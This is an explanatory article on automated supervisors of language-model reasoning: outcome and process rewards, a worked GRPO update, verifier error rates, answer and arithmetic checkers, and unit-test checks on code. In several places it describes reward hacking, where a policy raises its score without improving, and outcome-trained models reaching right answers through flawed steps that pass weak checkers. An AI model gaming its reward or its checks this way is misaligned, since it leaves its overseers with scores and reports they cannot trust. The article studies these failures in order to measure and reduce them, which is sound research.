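# What Counts as a Usable Supervisor for Language Model Reasoning

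## What is model-based supervision of reasoning?

In model-based supervision of reasoning, a program or a trained model, rather than a person, judges how a language model works through a problem. The judge can be as simple as a calculator or a script that compares two numbers, or it can be another language model as large as the one it supervises. Developers use its judgments to pick the best of several answers and to train the supervised model to give better ones.

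A language model's reasoning is text, which it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Large models solve hard problems more often if they write out the working before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this working a *chain of thought* in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that went straight to the answer gave 27. With a worked example in its prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. In other tests, when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps at all. That is some evidence that the model uses what it writes. But the text is not a transcript of the computation inside the network, so a supervisor that scores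 the steps is evaluating only the text and not that computation.

People did some of the judging in the early experiments, but training can produce more answers than any team of annotators could read. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected human marks on individual reasoning steps and ended up with 1,560 usable solutions for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the first of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or more than five million answers in total.

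In reinforcement learning, the model that does the reasoning is called the *policy*. A *supervisor* is any program or model that scores the policy's reasoning or answers. A supervisor that only labels them right or wrong is usually called a *verifier* or *checker*.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer only. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two as rewards:

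$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the final answer, $T$ the number of steps, and $r_t$ the score of step $t$ given everything before it. Suppose the policy had written 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 10. The outcome reward would be 0, which doesn't identify the line that failed. A process reward could be 1 for the first line and 0 for the second.

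Process supervision looks strictly better in that example, but step scores are harder to obtain than outcome scores. Comparing a final answer with a reference answer is easy and, if the comparison is sound, hard to cheat. A middle step usually has no reference, since many routes lead to the same answer. Its score has to come from people or from a trained model, called a *process reward model* (PRM). *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine both kinds of reward, notes that a trained scorer can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

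The case for process supervision came before the experiments. *The spectrum* (2022), a post by Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, argued that process supervision works on long-horizon tasks where outcomes aren't available, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. The second argument is weaker when a trained model does the scoring, because a policy can game its step scores too. Ought mostly had human supervisors in mind. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), also from Ought, notes that authors mean different things by both "process" and "supervision". In that work, the supervisor is the human developer who inspects each sub-task of a program.

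### Choosing, labelling and rewarding

The simplest way to use a supervisor is to select among candidate solutions. In *best-of-N*, a developer samples N solutions from the policy, scores each with the supervisor, and submits the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues got slightly better results with a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and selects the answer with the largest total. Selection doesn't change the policy, so a mistake by the supervisor affects only one answer.

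A supervisor can also label data to train another supervisor. A script that compares final answers can mark hundreds of thousands of sampled solutions right or wrong, and a model trained on those labels, including any incorrect ones, can then score solutions to problems that have no reference answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used rule-based judgments of this sort to create its reward model's training data.

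In reinforcement learning, the supervisor's verdict serves as the reward. The supervisor scores the policy's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training can also pass the supervisor's errors on to the policy. When the reward comes from an automatic checker, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

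### One GRPO update by hand

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one update into sampling, scoring, normalisation and the change to the weights. With a small group of samples, all but the last step can be written out by hand.

Take the apple question again and sample four answers from the policy: 9, 27, 10 and 9. The checker compares each with the reference answer, 9, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer did than its group:

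$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In this group of four, the mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two answers that ended in 9 and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other two. To keep the step small, GRPO clips how far the probabilities may move in one update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Much of GRPO's appeal is that the group average replaces the second trained model that the older algorithm PPO needs, which is usually about the same size as the policy.

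All tokens in an answer share one advantage. If the answer that ended in 10 began with the correct line 23 − 20 = 3, the update makes that line less likely, along with the mistake that followed it. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, their scores don't differ and the policy learns nothing from the question. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

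The formula does not correct the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the fourth answer had read "nine" and the checker had failed to match it with 9. The rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, and the advantages would be about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The update would push the correct fourth answer down as strongly as the two wrong ones.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers to train its first model and based all rewards on rules. These rules rewarded mathematics answers that matched the reference answer, code that passed test cases, and responses that used the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used no trained reward models, either outcome or process, for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs.

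### Counting a supervisor's errors

Suppose a policy writes 200 solutions, half of them correct, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each one.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor accepts, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 10%. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, which equals 1 − FNR, here 90%. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 90 out of 110, or 82%.

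*Youden's J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines the two error rates:

$$J = 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

In the table, J is 0.7. If the supervisor's verdict is used as a reward, a correct solution receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one receives 0.2, and J is the difference between them. A perfect supervisor has a J of 1. One that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative J and is misleading. This is why the sign of J matters so much in the training theory of Rad and colleagues.

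J alone doesn't show how errors are split between false positives and false negatives, though. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, a paper on diagnostic tests, notes that J is a fair summary when both kinds of error are about equally serious. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, compare two hypothetical medical tests with the same J of 0.78. One has a 20% FPR and a 2% FNR, and the other has the rates swapped. If half the patients are ill, a positive result is right 83.1% of the time with the first test and 97.6% with the second.

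Precision has a further complication, which is easy to miss in published results: it depends on how often the policy is right. Write $p$ for the policy's accuracy. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Keep the supervisor from the first table, with its 20% FPR and 10% FNR, and change only the policy:

| Policy's accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
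|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 162 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 98% |
| 50% | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 82% |
| 10% | 18 of 20 | 36 of 180 | 33% |

The supervisor and its J are the same in all three rows, but on problems that the policy nearly always gets wrong, two out of three accepted solutions are wrong. Medical researchers have long known about this effect. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV test with 99.7% recall and a 1.5% FPR. Only 13.7% of its positive results are correct in a general population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, compared with 95.2% in a group where 23.1% carry it. A published precision therefore depends on the policy and the set of problems as well as the supervisor. With the policy in the top row, a supervisor that accepts everything would have 90% precision, but its J would be 0.

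*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements of real supervisors on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based answer checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so its J was about 0.90. A language model in the same role had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J was about 0.50.

All of these figures depend on what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By that standard, the rule-based checker's FPR might be well above zero.

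### Verifiers for school arithmetic, 2021–2022

The best models in 2021 still failed on many school math word problems, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), they extrapolated from their results and estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems by ordinary fine-tuning.

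*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) fine-tuned a generator briefly on the GSM8K training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled every solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and a verifier.

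Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier did not help when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, so they inferred that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking. Accuracy rose as the generator produced more candidate solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding an incorrect solution that the verifier rates highly. They also acknowledged that some solutions labeled "correct" had flawed reasoning.

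Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried to measure that last problem. They used the same 70-billion-parameter base model and the same dataset, GSM8K, and varied the feedback. The outcome-based model started with only five worked examples in its prompt, then was trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based model was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The team also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on labels derived from the final answer, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work, and a process reward model (PRM) on labels from human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

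They reported two measures. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call "trace error", is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution has at least one wrong step, as judged by annotators on 200 problems per system.

| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
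| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome training | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

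The two approaches did about equally well on final answers, and outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of labelling per question, against hundreds for a full solution. But the outcome-only model's reasoning was clearly worse. This could happen because a filter on final answers keeps any solution that ends with the right number, however bad the reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

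Surprisingly, although the ORM was trained only on labels based on final answers, its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, so the ORM learned to check steps. This would explain why using an ORM to select solutions, or training a model against one, reduced reasoning error so much. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

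The reasoning figures are noisy. If an error counts only when both annotators mark it, the outcome-only model's 19.8% drops to 7.9%; if one annotator is enough, it rises to 31.7%. For the imitation model, the same range is 4.8% to 18.0%. Comparing the two models is also confounded, because the imitation model had thousands of human solutions to copy and the outcome-only model had five. The cleanest comparison is the imitation model before and after outcome training, where reasoning error did not change significantly (11.4% to 12.1%). So the experiment is decent evidence that outcome feedback leaves bad reasoning in place, but rather weak evidence that it produces bad reasoning. The tie on final answers did not hold in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which reported that process supervision also led to better final answers on the harder MATH problems.

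Some reasoning errors matter less than others when the final answer is right. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 solutions that had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a calculation slip too small to change the conclusion. Only two had no valid argument for their answer. Counting every reasoning error can therefore make a model look worse than it is. However, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six recurring ways that a single outcome-trained model reached right answers through flawed reasoning. In one of these, called "Miracle Steps", the solution jumps to the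 result through a passage that annotators could not follow.

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

### What a supervisor compares the reasoning with

Supervisors differ most usefully in the standard they apply. Some compare the reasoning with a *calculation*. A program recomputes an arithmetic step, or tests whether a final answer equals the reference answer. Cobbe and colleagues built a calculator into their generator, which overwrote the model's own result whenever the model wrote out a sum in the right format. It could correct 8 × 4 = 34. It could not tell whether the problem called for multiplying. (Their first version also had bugs, which cost about one percentage point of accuracy.)

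Others rely on *execution*. They run the policy's program on a set of tests, so the verdict covers only the inputs in those tests. Logic solvers and proof checkers such as Lean apply a *formal rule* to each inference. Gupta and Joshi group proof checkers with execution, but the guarantee differs because a proof covers every case of the statement it proves. The checker cannot verify that this statement captures the original problem.

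The remaining supervisors rely only on a *model's own judgment*, sometimes aided by a reference answer. They include Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, ORMs and PRMs, general language models prompted to act as judges, and generative verifiers, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes models that output only a score as lightweight but narrow and generative ones as able to handle more complex checks, while only symbolic verifiers provide formal guarantees. In practice, developers combine these families of supervisors. For example, the 2021 verifier relied on a model's judgment, but its training labels came from comparing final numbers, so a solution like Tyrion's would have been labeled "correct" in its training data.

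## What can arithmetic and answer checkers supervise?

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a model's reasoning to check by program. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, describes a typical script. It searches a solution for equations of the form A ∘ B = C, where ∘ is plus, minus, times or divided by. It evaluates A ∘ B with SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra, and marks the equation wrong if the result differs from C by more than a millionth.

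Suppose Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 9 pens. She has 39 left. Here are two wrong solutions, with the script's verdict on each line:

| Solution | Line | SymPy's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 4 = 46 | 48 | wrong |
| A | 46 − 9 = 37 | 37 | right |
| B | 12 + 4 = 16 | 16 | right |
| B | 16 − 9 = 7 | 7 | right |

The script finds the line with the arithmetic error in solution A. The second line passes because the script recomputes it from the numbers on that line, including the wrong 46. All of solution B passes, even though it adds boxes to pens, because the script, like the calculator in OpenAI's 2021 generator, can't determine which operation the problem calls for.

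Comparing the final answers with 39 would reject both solutions. This comparison misses a wrong operation only if the operation still gives the right number, as with 2 boxes of 2 pens, where adding and multiplying both give 4. The face-mask solution from DeepMind's 2022 experiment passes both the arithmetic check and the answer check, because 6 × 2 is 12 and 12 is the reference answer.

An arithmetic checker has to allow for rounding. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, accepts a result if it equals the recomputed value rounded to the number of decimals shown. So $0.92979^{2/3} = 0.9526$ passes and $0.92979^{2/3} = 0.95300$ fails, because the value to five decimals is 0.95263. This check wrongly rejected none of the 6,875 calculations it parsed in the benchmark's reference solutions.

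The larger weakness is text that the script can't parse, such as "four dozen pens makes 46", which contains no equation. Zhang's script passes any solution in which it finds no calculation, and it found at least one in only about 78% of the solutions with right answers. To allow for parsing failures, it also accepts one wrong calculation in five. A solution containing 9 × 5 = 50, Zhang's example of flawed reasoning behind a right answer, would therefore pass if it also contained four correct calculations.

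### When a model writes the check

A language model can read calculations that a script can't, but small models are bad at arithmetic. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested how well Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters could verify sums and differences of 3 to 10 three-digit numbers. Each length had 500 correct equations and 500 whose results were off by at most 5%. The models reasoned step by step before answering true or false. As the calculations got longer, the larger model's accuracy held steady, while the smaller model's fell sharply. Most of that loss disappeared when the smaller model instead wrote a short Python program to test the equation and an interpreter ran it.

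Kang and colleagues think that the small model lacks the capacity to memorise enough arithmetic facts. They support this with a theoretical result about verifying statements $a+b=c$, where $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to $M-1$. Any learner that gets close to the lowest possible error must satisfy

$$I(X;\theta\mid P)=\Omega(M^3) \text{ without a tool,} \qquad I(X;\theta\mid P)=0 \text{ with one.}$$

Here $X$ is the training examples, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P$ is the task. $I$ is mutual information, roughly the number of bits the weights hold about those particular examples. Without a tool, it grows at least as fast as $M^3$, which is a billion for three-digit numbers.

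This bound probably explains less than it seems to. A learner that has picked up the rule for carrying doesn't need the table, so the bound is about learning by rote. The experiment varied how many numbers a calculation contained, whereas the bound depends on how large they are. Kang and colleagues call the setting idealised and offer the result as a conceptual illustration.

Their method, T1, combines generated code with a trained reward model in two stages. For each candidate solution $y_i$ to a problem $x$, the small model writes a program that tests the solution. The program's verdict $f$ is 1 or 0, and it multiplies the reward model's score $r$:

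$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i}\; f(x,y_i)\times r(x,y_i)$$

A solution that the reward model scores at 0.9 drops to 0 if it fails the code check, and then ranks below a solution scored at 0.6 that passes. The check can eliminate a solution but can't raise the score of one that the reward model underrates. Because elimination is final, the model gets four tries at writing the program for each solution, and only one has to pass.

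Kang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling 64 solutions per problem and using the weighted vote described earlier. A single answer from the model was right 27.0% of the time. Selecting with a PRM gave 47.4%, selecting with the code check alone gave 52.4%, and both together gave 53.2%. With a generative verifier in place of the PRM, adding the code check raised accuracy from 45.4% to 50.6%. Running the generative verifier a second time without code gave only 46.0%, so the gain came from the code rather than from the extra computation. The code was also cheap, at about 611 tokens per solution against 4,431 for the generative verifier. (T1 also let the 1-billion model beat an 8-billion one, but the larger model had only one try at each problem.)

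In one example, the generated code caught an arithmetic error that the generative verifier missed. The policy had to find $x$, given that half the value of $3x-9$ is $x+37$. It doubled 37 to get 374 and ended with $x=383$. The generative verifier went through the solution line by line and approved every step, including the doubling. The generated program used SymPy to solve the original equation, compared the solution with 383 and printed "False".

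That program solved the problem again from the beginning rather than just checking a multiplication, so this kind of check could also catch solution B above, provided the model sets up the right calculation in its code. But SymPy evaluates exactly what the model wrote, so the verdict can be wrong if the model misread the problem.

The translation into code can also fail because of how numbers are represented. In another example, the policy correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}/4$ and the generative verifier accepted it, but the program rejected it. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a comparison between equivalent expressions in different forms. Here, one form was a decimal, because the program divided 27 by 16 in ordinary Python, took the square root of 1.6875, and compared the rounded result with an exact root.

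To measure such failures, Kang and colleagues compared the small model's code verdicts with those of GPT-4o mini, the larger model that had taught it to write the programs. When the small model's code rejected a solution, GPT-4o mini's code also rejected it 87% of the time. But the small model's code rejected only 69% of the solutions that GPT-4o mini's code rejected. That figure was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model, so using a bigger model to write the code didn't help much there. The code check also lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems, where setting up the calculation is presumably most of the work.

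### How answer checkers compare two answers

An answer checker doesn't need to see the steps, but it must find the final answer and decide whether it equals the reference. Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX typesetting code for ½, and the policy ends with 0.5 in a box. The checker first *extracts* the contents of the box. It then *normalises* both answers, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs. The two strings still differ, so it parses them into mathematical expressions and tests for *symbolic equivalence*, for example by checking whether their difference is zero. The difference here is zero, so the checker accepts the answer.

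Each of these stages can go wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of five common checkers. One lost the exponent when it parsed $a^2$, and another sometimes stalled. The Skywork team settled on a string comparison followed by a symbolic one. They also put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

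Most faults of this kind lead the checker to reject a correct answer. The same answer can be written in many forms, and the checker's rules cover only some of them, whereas two different answers rarely reduce to the same expression by accident. In measurements cited by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 99% and an average recall of 86% to 93% on mathematics. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Recognising an equivalent answer there often takes knowledge as well as algebra. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, give "NaCl" and "sodium chloride".

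Measuring wrong rejections normally requires someone to decide which answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection is a false negative, and no judge is needed to confirm it. Changing the meaning on purpose, for instance by adding 1 to a number, tests for false positives in the same way. Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

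The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that a checker ought to handle. Two of them were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. A model's published accuracy therefore depends partly on the checker's settings, which papers almost never report.

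A third checker never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it couldn't parse them. It also allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. Its overall false positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16.0%, an average that hides this threshold. The tolerance might be harmless for questions about money or measurements, but if a problem asks for a count and the correct answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

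Xin's percentages are not error rates for real training, because Xin trained no models and a policy may hardly ever produce some of the rewrites. Measuring how often checkers reject correct answers in practice requires examining the answers that policies produce.

### Giving rejected answers a second look

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer a large collection of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the model's answers. Two larger language models reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the two models on one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

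The 38.5% is the share of *rejections* that were wrong, not the false negative rate, so, like precision, it varies with the policy. If a checker has a 10% false negative rate and no false positives, and the policy is right on 180 of 200 problems, the checker rejects 18 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and 47% of its rejections are mistakes.

Early in GRPO training, the checker marked every answer wrong for half of the questions, while the reviewing models did so for only 35%. The checker's errors therefore wasted about 15% of the questions, because GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer gets zero reward. These were hard questions, on which a rare success is especially informative.

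Xu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to review only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Because it skips accepted answers, it takes only about 6% of training time, but it also can't remove the checker's false positives. It adds a false positive whenever it wrongly reverses a rejection.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, training with TinyV changed final accuracy as follows:

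| Test set | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% |

The ten-point gain is on 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to verify, and the training questions also came from problems with known false negatives. On the other test sets the changes are small, and one is negative. A second policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by about five points on AMC but lost one on Olympiad Bench. TinyV therefore seems well worth the extra 6% if the training questions have answers that are hard to verify, but these results give little reason to add it for questions with plain numerical answers.

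### Does rewarding right answers improve the steps?

Even a perfect answer checker would supervise only the last line of a solution. Whether the steps improve along with it is disputed. The most developed argument that they do comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It rests on one assumption, which they call the Logic Prior: correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Write $\alpha$ for the first probability, $\beta$ for the second, $p_c$ for the share of solutions with correct reasoning and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are then

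$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha>\beta$, the average advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning, so each update should make correct reasoning more common, even though the checker does not check the reasoning itself. For example, if 20% of solutions have correct reasoning, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mean reward is 0.26 and the average advantages are +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for incorrect reasoning.

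These are averages, though. In this example, a solution with flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of +1.69, the same as a correct solution. Training therefore discourages bad reasoning only when it produces a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues print a flawed solution that an arithmetic checker and an answer checker would both pass. The solution is to a competition question about the diagonals of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no RLVR training, treated the rhombus as a square and put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place. It then solved the resulting equation correctly and got 480, which is the right answer.

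Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes such solutions rarer by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR. They first measured *coverage*, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is right, which they call Pass@K. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as K grew. Some researchers take this to mean that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions sooner. Wen and colleagues then counted a right answer only if another language model also approved the reasoning. By this measure, CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on easier tests such as MATH-500, and it disappeared on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

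They also repeated the training and tracked the solutions over time. Among solutions with right answers, the share with approved reasoning rose from early in training. But on questions that the policy had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the median share stopped rising at about 0.7. The formula predicts this once $\beta$ gets close to 1. If flawed solutions to a question also reach the right answer every time, $\alpha-\beta$ is zero and the policy has nothing more to learn from that question. Wen and colleagues expected $\beta$ to fall during training, but on these questions it must have risen.

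Every CoT-Pass@K measurement depends on a judge, and the one Wen and colleagues used turns out to be poor. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 solutions with right answers and changed one number in the middle of each. The judge accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered copies. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference, and the judge even accepted most solutions whose final answer was wrong. Two larger judges rejected wrong answers but missed the altered numbers just as often. A single altered number in a long solution is a smaller fault than mistaking a rhombus for a square, and Wen and colleagues checked many of their judge's verdicts by hand, but the audit still makes the size of their effect hard to trust.

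Another of their experiments depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned the untrained model on solutions sampled at different stages of RLVR and found that later solutions made better training material. Fine-tuning on solutions from the fully trained model nearly reproduced that model's performance on AIME. This is good evidence that something about the written reasoning improves. Oddly, the result held even for solutions that the judge had marked as flawed, so the improvement was not simply a reduction in errors that the judge could find.

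Other studies are less favourable to answer rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that they are not enough to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning, or to let someone else verify the answer from that reasoning alone. A small amount of supervised training on good solutions beforehand helped with both. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes what a model outputs rather than how it represents arithmetic errors internally, which is compatible with an improvement in the written steps. In the small models compared in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome produced the highest share of valid solutions, though this was only 0.60.

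Zhang's experiment tests what happens when a program checks the steps as well as the answer. In each of five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained on the ones that passed a filter. Keeping every solution with a right answer raised test accuracy from 80.5% to a peak of 86.6%, but it then fell to 85.8%. A stricter filter also applied the arithmetic check, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. It discarded about 34% of the solutions with right answers, and accuracy reached 91.0%.

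Some of the discarded solutions, which Zhang calls lucky guesses, were probably sound. The filter can flag a quantity merely because its value changes by more than half over several steps, as a shop's stock of pens might on a busy day. The gain in accuracy holds whether or not the discarded solutions were guesses, and it came from checks that are easy to run and fairly crude. The result covers one model trained on school arithmetic, where much of the reasoning is calculation that a program can recompute.

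## What can running code and tests supervise?

If the policy's output is a program, a supervisor can run it. A *unit test* pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return, and the usual reward for code is 1 if the program passes every test in its suite and 0 otherwise. Very different programs can pass the same tests, which avoids most of the formatting problems of answer checkers. But a program that passes may still be wrong on inputs outside the suite.

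Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python tasks. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In essence, ChatGPT wrote:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
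```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order.

| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] | pass |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | pass |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | pass |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | fail |

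In a set this small, standard Python places whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, but 8 comes out first because its remainder is 0. HumanEval included the first three inputs but not the fourth, so it counted the program as correct.

### How many wrong programs pass

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. ChatGPT reads a task's reference solution and writes about 30 inputs. A script then makes small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. The reference solution's output on each input becomes the expected answer. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1, and the scores of almost all 26 models fell. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the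 original tests beat it on the expanded set.

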